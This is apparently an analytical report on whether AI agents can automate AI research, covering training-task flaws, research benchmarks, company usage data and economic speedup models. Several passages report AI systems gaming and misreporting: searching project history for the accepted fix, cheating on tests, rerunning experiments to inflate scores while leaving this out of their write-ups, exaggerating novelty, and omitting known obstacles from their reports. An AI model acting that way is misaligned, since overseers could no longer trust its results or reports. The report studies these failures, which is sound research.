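Auditing added 2.4 and 2.7 points. A common shortcut, replacing the tasks that the model never solves, gave no such gain, even though most of those tasks had faulty tests. Tasks on which every attempt earns zero hardly affect training, so the harmful faulty tasks are those the model sometimes passes. These supplied about a fifth of the groups the model could learn from.

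In one of these tasks, the issue asked for a warning message without giving its wording, but the test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in a group added the warning, and two happened to use the required wording. Four others failed only that test. GRPO therefore rewards guessing the wording over fixing the problem.

The evidence on stronger tests is mixed. Liu and colleagues used an agent to repair tests that accepted wrong patches, and it succeeded on 92% of the tasks. They then trained on 4,889 of these tasks with the old tests and again with the new ones, running each version only once. Training with the new tests gave higher scores at every checkpoint, and the score after 200 steps (59.1%) was higher than any the old tests gave in 350 (55.5%). Zhang and colleagues found no detectable gain, but their extra tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about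 a quarter of the wrong patches, whereas Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task in their set. SWE-bench's own tests also accept some wrong patches, so we can't tell from its scores whether a model has learned to write fewer of them.

### Whether the pressure grows

The opposing view is that people can't repair checks fast enough, because more capable models find more ways around them. One loophole is that the software containers used in training often contain the project's full history, including the accepted fix. Snowflake reports that in one run, the share of rollouts that searched this history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

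Loose tests didn't have this effect in Zhang and colleagues' runs. The researchers trained a model without the extra tests, then ran those tests on its passing patches. The extra tests covered 143 tasks, and on those they rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout the 80 training steps, so the wrong patches they could catch didn't become more or less common. This is probably because searching the history works on every task, so the model can learn it as a single habit, whereas each loose test has its own gap and the model never sees the tests. Egashira and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since one magic word worked on every problem. But 80 steps is a short run, and longer training might teach a model which kinds of mistake usually go unnoticed.

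The evidence that pressure grows with ability itself is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier models and in ways that took skill, but METR notes that prompts and task wording also affect cheating. In the Kevin kernel study, the model that learned to cheat was a less capable one with 7 billion parameters. OpenAI says better models also make flaws in tests easier to find. Careful human review hasn't been enough on its own, since flaws remained in SWE-bench Verified after three experts had examined each problem.

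Developers can close a loophole completely once they know about it. When Liu and colleagues deleted the project histories and blocked network access, an agent's cheating fell from 19 of 60 trials to none, and its success rate fell from 65% to 50%. Loopholes are hard to notice in time because the training score rises whether or not the work is good. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with the old, loose tests, it appeared to master 40.9% of its training tasks by step 250, compared with 29.0% with the stronger tests, but it did worse on new problems.

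Finding such errors takes a second check that isn't used in training. For ordinary software this can be another test that runs in seconds, but checking a script that lowers a small model's loss may require many more runs with new random seeds, or a run on a larger model, which takes far more compute.

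## Case studies: research in which the agent must choose the approach

In most scored benchmarks, the agent receives a working solution and improves it. Some newer ones still score the result but withhold the method, so the agent has to decide what to try. *ResearchGym*, published in February 2026, builds five such tasks from papers that AI conferences had singled out in 2025. For each task, the designers deleted the paper's own method but kept its data, its scoring program and the older methods it was compared with. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baseline, which is the best of the older methods.

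A program can check the final result, as in the nanoGPT speedrun, but scores are less useful during the work because a low early score doesn't show whether a new method is bad or only needs better code and settings.

The main agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. It made three attempts at each task, each limited to 12 hours on one processor and $10 of model use. Only one of the 15 attempts beat the baseline. The table shows the best attempt at each task (higher scores are better).

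| Task | Best attempt | Baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new classes without forgetting old ones | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Split materials-science text into useful units | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Find the text that matches an image | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Find the image that matches a text | 70.0 | 69.9 | 70.3 |
| Explain time-series predictions, first measure | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
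| Explain time-series predictions, second measure | 0.525 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Reinforcement learning with replayed experience | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The one success came on the time-series task. The paper says this attempt surpassed the human solution, but it did so on only one of the two measures. The reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline matches the average of a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second. The paper also expresses scores as a share of the published result, which makes the failures look better than they were. An accuracy of 80.4 on the first task is 91% of the published result, but the baseline was already at 99%.

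The researchers gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, but most made no further progress. The agents' ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 attempts at the first task, every method was a variant of the same design.

Even when the researchers told the agent the central idea of the deleted method, it failed to beat any baseline. On the reinforcement learning task, the hint was to use a model that generates extra practice data. The agent's plan showed that it had understood the hint, but its generator never produced any data, and its final score was 71.

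Somewhat newer systems had similar trouble, even with twice the budget. The closest, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.5, reached 98.5% of the published result on the first task, about the same as the baseline.

### Matching a method the models had not seen

Epoch AI ran a similar test, called InnovationEval, with stronger models and far more compute. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Their task was to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training on text. The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong, recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

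On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would score 53.5. But Sol's method made training much slower and seems to copy earlier techniques. At similar training times, the part of the improvement that Owen and Bye count as legitimate was only 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

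Both models had claimed more, but Owen and Bye excluded the gains that came from repeating almost identical training runs. The models repeated runs when they stopped making progress, so that luck would sooner or later produce a higher score. Their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye also found that both write-ups exaggerated how new the methods were.

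Developers who used such a task for training would have to rerun each submitted method with new random seeds, which would add to the compute needed for a check that already takes a lot of it.

The results for newer models are harder to interpret, because these models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. As in ResearchGym, knowing the idea was not enough. Neither model matched the paper's result, and Fable 5 did not match it even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

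This is a single test against a single paper, and the standard is high because papers that attract attention mostly describe ideas that worked, while the many failed projects of human researchers stay unpublished. Neither test gave people the same task with the same budget, and a capable researcher with 3,000 processor-hours might also fail to match SDPO. The results show that the agents can't yet do this reliably, but they don't show how far the agents are behind people.

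### Two research questions, graded by the people who had answered them

Both of those tests supply a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that too in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission, a method they call shadow evaluation. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

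The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for that data. A useful alarm has to ignore changes in the data that don't reduce accuracy.

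Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open scaffold, with $3,000 of model credits, rented processors and full web access. The researchers gave it five days, then extended this to six when the first drafts fell short of the agents' own standard. They set the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

David Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, gave the personality paper a 2 out of 6, a reject. Viet Nguyen, of the University of Toronto, gave the alarm paper a 1, a strong reject. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%.

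The engineering went much better than the collaborators had expected. Nine of eleven had thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Both reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. After that, the projects went wrong in five ways.

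**Weak judgement.** The agents tested good ideas on data that couldn't show whether they were right. The personality agent chose five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. It had also trained the model on text typical of those traits, so the counts could rise even if the model had learned only the vocabulary. The alarm agent tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would, which Nguyen called "proof by example".

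**Unused budget.** The agents spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The personality agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose a method after five, when a quick test looked promising. It never tried the two alternatives in its plan.

**Poor response to criticism.** Each agent could have its draft reviewed by a second AI agent that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen made later, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

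**No effective backtracking.** The alarm agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left to start again, but instead it wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report failure.

**Ignored instructions.** Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so they would have been rejected without review. Each agent also had a credit for the best AI reviewing tool available, but only one agent used it.

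Unlike Epoch AI's models, these agents didn't inflate their results. The personality agent dropped its main claim after a fair comparison with a rival method overturned it. The agent may have done so because it had no score to raise, but the two studies also used different models and scaffolds, so comparing them can't establish the reason.

### What two rejections can show

The study had only two questions, and each paper had only one grader. Africa and Nguyen are co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers. They may have favoured their own approaches. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, but a good answer to the question could have had a different point.

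The AI reviewer's objections make it less likely that bias explains the verdicts, since that reviewer had no approach of its own to defend. The details of the reviews are also persuasive. For example, Nguyen pointed out that the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The scaffold is another possible cause. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. To test this, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by using a real dataset with naturally occurring changes, but again its experiments were too small and it contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly before it began testing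 its chosen method at scale.

The team leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they say so in the paper. They published the reviews and asked other experts to judge the work. They concede that AI progress may not depend much on open-ended research. For instance, OpenAI claims that Sol trained a smaller model from a loosely specified prompt (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*). Such work could save researchers weeks without needing a new idea.

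### Missing checks or missing practice

These failures may come from decisions that no program can score. An agent can't run a test to find out whether six failed signals are enough to give up on an idea, or which data would convince an expert. If so, training on scored tasks would speed up the work around these decisions without improving the decisions themselves. Two of the study's leaders take roughly this view in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They expect fast progress where success is easy to verify, such as making AI systems more efficient, but not explosive progress across the field. The team's earlier work offers some support. In a similar setup, the older Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own, so project length can't be the only obstacle.

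The other explanation is that the agents have bad habits that longer scored tasks could correct. When Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, it probably lost points. A model rewarded for the final score on many such projects might learn to give a good method more time, even if nobody scored that decision. The best agents are already more patient when they are given the recipe and the measure. Fable 5 rechecked its earlier decisions in the speedrun, and in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* it improved on the best known script for training an image classifier quickly, which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether training on such tasks is the reason.

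ResearchGym and InnovationEval help separate these explanations. Their agents had a score and still abandoned good methods or spent their time badly, so the lack of a check during the project can't be the whole cause. However, having a score during a project is different from having trained on thousands of scored projects, and none of these studies tested the effect of training.

Such training would be difficult. A group of eight attempts at InnovationEval could use 24,000 processor-hours. Eight attempts at a ResearchGym task would need at most 96, which is feasible, but success is rare. If each attempt had a 1 in 15 chance of beating the baseline, all eight would fail 58% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from a pass-or-fail reward in those cases. A graded score would help, but it could also encourage the model to make minor improvements to the baseline. And if the deleted method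 was in the model's training data, as it apparently was in Astra's, the task would reward recalling that method instead of inventing one.

For research without a score, an AI reviewer could supply the reward, much as Falck and colleagues used a rubric-based judge for replications. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this might work, because their AI reviewers recognised weak papers that the agents couldn't fix. But every paper in the study was weak, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and its rewards would be useless for training.

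The second explanation fits some of the failures better than others. A program can easily check page limits, unspent money and the number of repeated runs, and developers may not need training to fix failures of this kind. The Codex scaffold, for example, was set up to restart the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. Choosing data that would answer the question is much harder to score. To find out whether practice also improves that choice, researchers could train a model on many ResearchGym-style projects and run shadow evaluations before and after training, with graders who don't know which version wrote which paper.

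## Reports from inside AI companies

Case studies can follow only a few projects, but AI companies see far more because their own researchers give agents work every day. OpenAI has published the most detail, in two posts. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it now had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's update to *Research acceleration* followed on 18 November.

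### How often agents finish the work

For the September post, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI agent looked for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. According to a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Research acceleration*, the data came from a random 2% of conversations between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed a person to step in at least once.

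The November update reports how often agents finished tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but agents are reliable only on much shorter tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of about 16 minutes. The figure is about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI estimate upwards because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests, or from faulty tools. A researcher who hands an agent three hours of work therefore still has to check the result. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

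The cause of the rise is also unclear. OpenAI's researchers moved to newer models during these months, and training on scored tasks is only one way a new model can differ from an old one.

### Success by kind of work

OpenAI also broke down the results by kind of work. The table includes those figures, others from the November update that TechRadar reports, and two from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication and analysis are whole phases in Epoch AI's list of research work, while most of the other kinds of work in the table are narrower. The last column does not come from OpenAI.

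| Kind of work | Unaided success | Can a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Partly |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Rarely |
| Communication | 69% | No |
| Analysis | 58% | Partly |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Mostly |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Mostly |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | Partly |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | Yes |

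Agents do worst at serving code, the code that runs a finished model for its users, even though engineers can measure its correctness, speed and cost. They do well at communication, which has no automatic check. At first sight this is the opposite of the verifiability skew, the tendency of training to raise ability most where a program can check success.

But the skew is about how much ability rises, and the table gives only its current level. Language models could write clear summaries before companies trained them on scored tasks. If communication had risen from 65% to 69% since March, and serving code from 5% to 25%, the gains would fit the skew well and the table would look the same. To test the skew, OpenAI would have to publish earlier rates for each kind of work, measured in the same way.

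The table counts against the simpler claim that agents are now best at the tasks a program can check, unless something other than ability produced the ranking.

### Why serving code might come last

Serving code may be hard to practise on even though its performance is easy to measure. A unit test takes seconds, but engineers may need many machines and realistic traffic to find out whether a change keeps a service fast under heavy load. The work would then fail two of Wei's conditions, that checks should be quick and that many should run at once. A different problem is that a training environment can run perfectly and still reward wrong answers, as Snowflake found when it audited software tasks. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. It would be more convincing if agents did much better at single kernels, which are easy to time, than at the rest of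 the serving system.

Agents can still produce valuable results when their success rate is low. If each attempt at a task has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of four will succeed 68% of the time. When results are easy to measure, engineers can keep the successful attempt and discard the rest. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve its serving software and cut serving costs by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. Because OpenAI says only that Sol "helped", it's unclear how much of the work people did.

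Researchers may also give agents harder serving tasks. Task length is one part of difficulty, and it could easily explain the success rates at the top of the table. Checking on a training run may take a person 15 minutes, and by Naam's estimate agents succeed at about 80% of tasks that short. The rates at the bottom are harder to explain by length alone. Launching a training run would have to take as long as the average task in the four-to-eight-hour group, and a typical serving task would have to take even longer.

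Reported success rates also depend on who decides what counts as success. Broken serving code fails visibly, but a mediocre summary may do no obvious harm. Leaving out uncertain cases can widen the gap between the reported rates for these two kinds of task. Suppose 25 of 100 serving tasks clearly succeed and 75 clearly fail, while 40 of 100 communication tasks clearly succeed, 18 clearly fail and 42 remain uncertain. The published rates would be 25% and 69%, but the true rate for communication could be anything from 40% to 82%. OpenAI excluded uncertain cases in September, but Naam notes that it updated its methods in November, so this example may not describe the newer figures.

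An agent's own account of its work could also mislead the judge. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. But poor judging is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because nearly two-thirds of the recorded successes in communication would have to be failures for its success rate to be as low as that of serving code.

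The last explanation is that researchers changed what they delegate, which OpenAI warns may have affected the results. This explanation matters most for the rise since March. The September post reports that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, grew notably between January and August, which would raise the average even if agents had not improved. It also reports that researchers delegated more high-level and long tasks, which would lower the average.

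A change in what researchers delegate probably can't explain the rise by itself. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, slightly below their current rate on serving code, the lowest in the table. If today's rates had applied in March, the average would have been that low only if researchers had delegated almost nothing but serving code. This assumes that the rates for each kind of work hold for two-to-four-hour tasks, where they may be lower. OpenAI could settle this by giving its current agents a sample of the requests its researchers made in March.

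Each of these explanations could still be part of the cause, but the posts make it unlikely that length or lenient judging produced the whole ranking, or that delegation produced the whole rise. The posts don't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the tasks for every kind of work were equally difficult and judged equally strictly.

### Spending and running time

Other figures in the posts measure how much researchers use agents. The first row shows the median researcher by daily spending, and the second shows the researcher at the 90th percentile. September's values come from TechRadar.

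| Daily use at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The spending figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, not what the agents cost the company to run. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model. Median spending stayed near zero through February, rose slowly to about $150 a day by June and levelled off into July. It then climbed steeply, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

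Measuring agent use by running time avoids the problem of prices. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" (eight hours of an agent running) for every workday of human labour. iXBT reports that the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October, up from 0.5 in May. Over two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. But this measure counts time spent on hopeless approaches the same as time spent on successful ones.

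The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that "output" for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December. The figure appears in a passage about usage, so it presumably refers to the text that agents generate rather than research results. A 124-fold rise in research results would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other publications.

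Some of the evidence is closer to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which by itself allows more experiments. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main channel for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't think they moved to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding its help sessions. These changes in behaviour are useful evidence because they don't depend on people's ratings of a model. They show that agents are good at solving everyday technical problems, which are a bottleneck in research, but not that the research itself is getting better.

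OpenAI writes that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks they can't do will take up more of researchers' time and determine how fast the research goes.

### Shares of code and shares of research

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google's figure is of little use for comparing the companies today because it is two years old and counts something different.

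Claude's share of the code can be the same whether or not it saves engineers time. If engineers used to write 100 lines a day and Claude now writes 80 of them, the engineers save most of their coding time. If they still write 100 lines and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is also 80%, but the engineers save no time and have five times as much code to maintain. A line of routine test code also counts as much toward the share as a line that changes how a model learns.

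Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research and development is automated. Claude "led" under 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. All of the measured tasks had some supervision.

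This index is more informative than a share of code, but it has a threshold. If Claude could do slightly less than half of each of many tasks in February and slightly more than half in August, the index would jump even though little had changed. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. A model may rate work like its own too highly, or miss the same mistakes when rating work as when doing it. Human ratings of a sample of the tasks would show how serious this problem is.

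### Who had the ideas

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, to a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae describes a smaller poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024.

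These researchers clearly value their agents highly. But the questions were hypothetical, and a team that has organised its work around agents would struggle for a while without them, even if it had worked well before they existed. The answers don't mean that agents do 40% of the research either, since a team would presumably give up the colleagues it could most easily spare. The agents also don't cost the same as one engineer. At list prices, $2,400 of agent use a day comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

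OpenAI also asked who came up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people, with models helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November update, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

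Codex made its first reported contributions in pre-training, which may matter because validation loss gives researchers there an unusually clear measure of success. Post-training has to improve qualities that are harder to score, such as helpfulness. If models learn better judgement from scored work, the improvement should appear first in pre-training. However, the evidence is only a few people's memories of one model, and it is hard to divide the credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. Codex might also be repeating suggestions from papers in its training data.

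Staff still think they are better than agents at choosing which ideas deserve attention and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Infobae reports complaints that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before using it in larger experiments. One pre-training researcher agreed that people are better at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would last. High-level planning makes up a very small share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This is weaker evidence that the agents plan badly, because a plan takes few words and researchers may not ask for one.

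### METR's review of Anthropic

Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI models, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. METR has done the most to check such claims. It spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

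The review shows that asking employees reveals little about how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain may not carry over to the whole company, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People can even be wrong about whether AI helps at all. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 METR experiment in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

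Companies can also understate their progress. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

For its own estimate, METR measured progress with an index of tasks that are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the real improvement if models are getting better fastest at those tasks. The staff METR interviewed said that research advances mainly through people working with AI, and that AI has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

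Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the removed details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding which methods worked, but a much weaker one for withholding a check on the 26%, because people outside the company could rate a random sample of the same tasks and publish only how often they agreed with Claude.

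## Field data and economic models: from faster coding to faster AI progress

Faster coding speeds up research only if the extra code leads to more finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company that gives its developers unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the product) per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

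The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise may be unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Two alternative methods put the gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. However, He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

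The extra pull requests look like real work. The median size of a pull request rose from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't undo changes more often, so quality probably didn't collapse, though this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human review in a much larger sample, where reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on code with and without signs of AI use.

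Merging more code also doesn't necessarily produce proportionately more finished software. In a study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports growth in new software packages and other public coding activity, but cautions that these counts don't show how much more usable software was produced or whether coding agents caused the increase.

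None of these studies assigned AI use at random. METR did in its 2025 trial, and found that AI slowed developers down, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is a poor guide to today's agents. Other controlled experiments, reviewed by He and colleagues, found that AI made developers 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks.

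*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Their estimate may be right, but the survey had no comparison group to test it against.

### The limit set by the remaining work

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster kernel can shorten a training run, also applies to whole projects. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, that share takes s/k of the project's original time and the rest still takes 1 − s, so the project becomes faster by a factor of

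$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − s).

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI makes half of the work on a project ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up that half by a factor of 100 instead raises the overall speedup only to 2.0, but extending the tenfold speedup to 80% of the work raises it to 3.6.

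The table also shows that research could speed up a great deal before AI can do all of it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the report for overlooking this possibility.

Applying the formula to Demirer and colleagues' results gives a rough estimate of s for ordinary software. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have made up about 36% of the work. This is only an illustration, because it treats coding activity as a measure of speed. The share for AI research is unknown outside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would help to estimate that share.

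The formula assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before. In He and colleagues' study, reviewers had more to do because their coworkers were producing more code. If half of a project becomes ten times as fast but the other half takes 20% longer, the overall speedup falls from 1.8 to 1.5.

It also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half deciding what to test. If coding becomes ten times as fast and the mix stays the same, coding will take up only 9% of the week. But the researcher could keep coding for half the week and test ten times as many ideas, with less thought about each one. This works well if the extra tests can make up for less careful choices.

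Economists often describe such a trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output rises by a factor of kˢ. With k = 10, output rises by a factor of 3.2 for s = 0.5 and 6.3 for s = 0.8, both above the ceilings in the table. This model has no ceiling because extra code always helps, although each further increase helps less.

Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses economic models to interpret this figure. If coding is half of research, the Cobb-Douglas function gives 2.8 times the research for eight times the code. Kwa finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every model he tries. This result assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Demirer and colleagues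 found a small rise in releases, which is a good reason to doubt that the extra lines are worth as much as the old ones.

### Whether experiments hold back extra researchers

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If a company could run ten times as many AI researchers on the same number of processors, its progress would depend on how well the extra researchers could make up for a lack of experiments.

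Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. For example, extra researchers might save computing power by designing smaller experiments, stopping bad runs early or writing faster kernels. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for processors.

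A standard way to write research output Y is

$$Y = \left[a L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where L is research labour, including AI's, E is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. (At σ = 1 this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.) The table gives labour a weight of one half and keeps computing power fixed.

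| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

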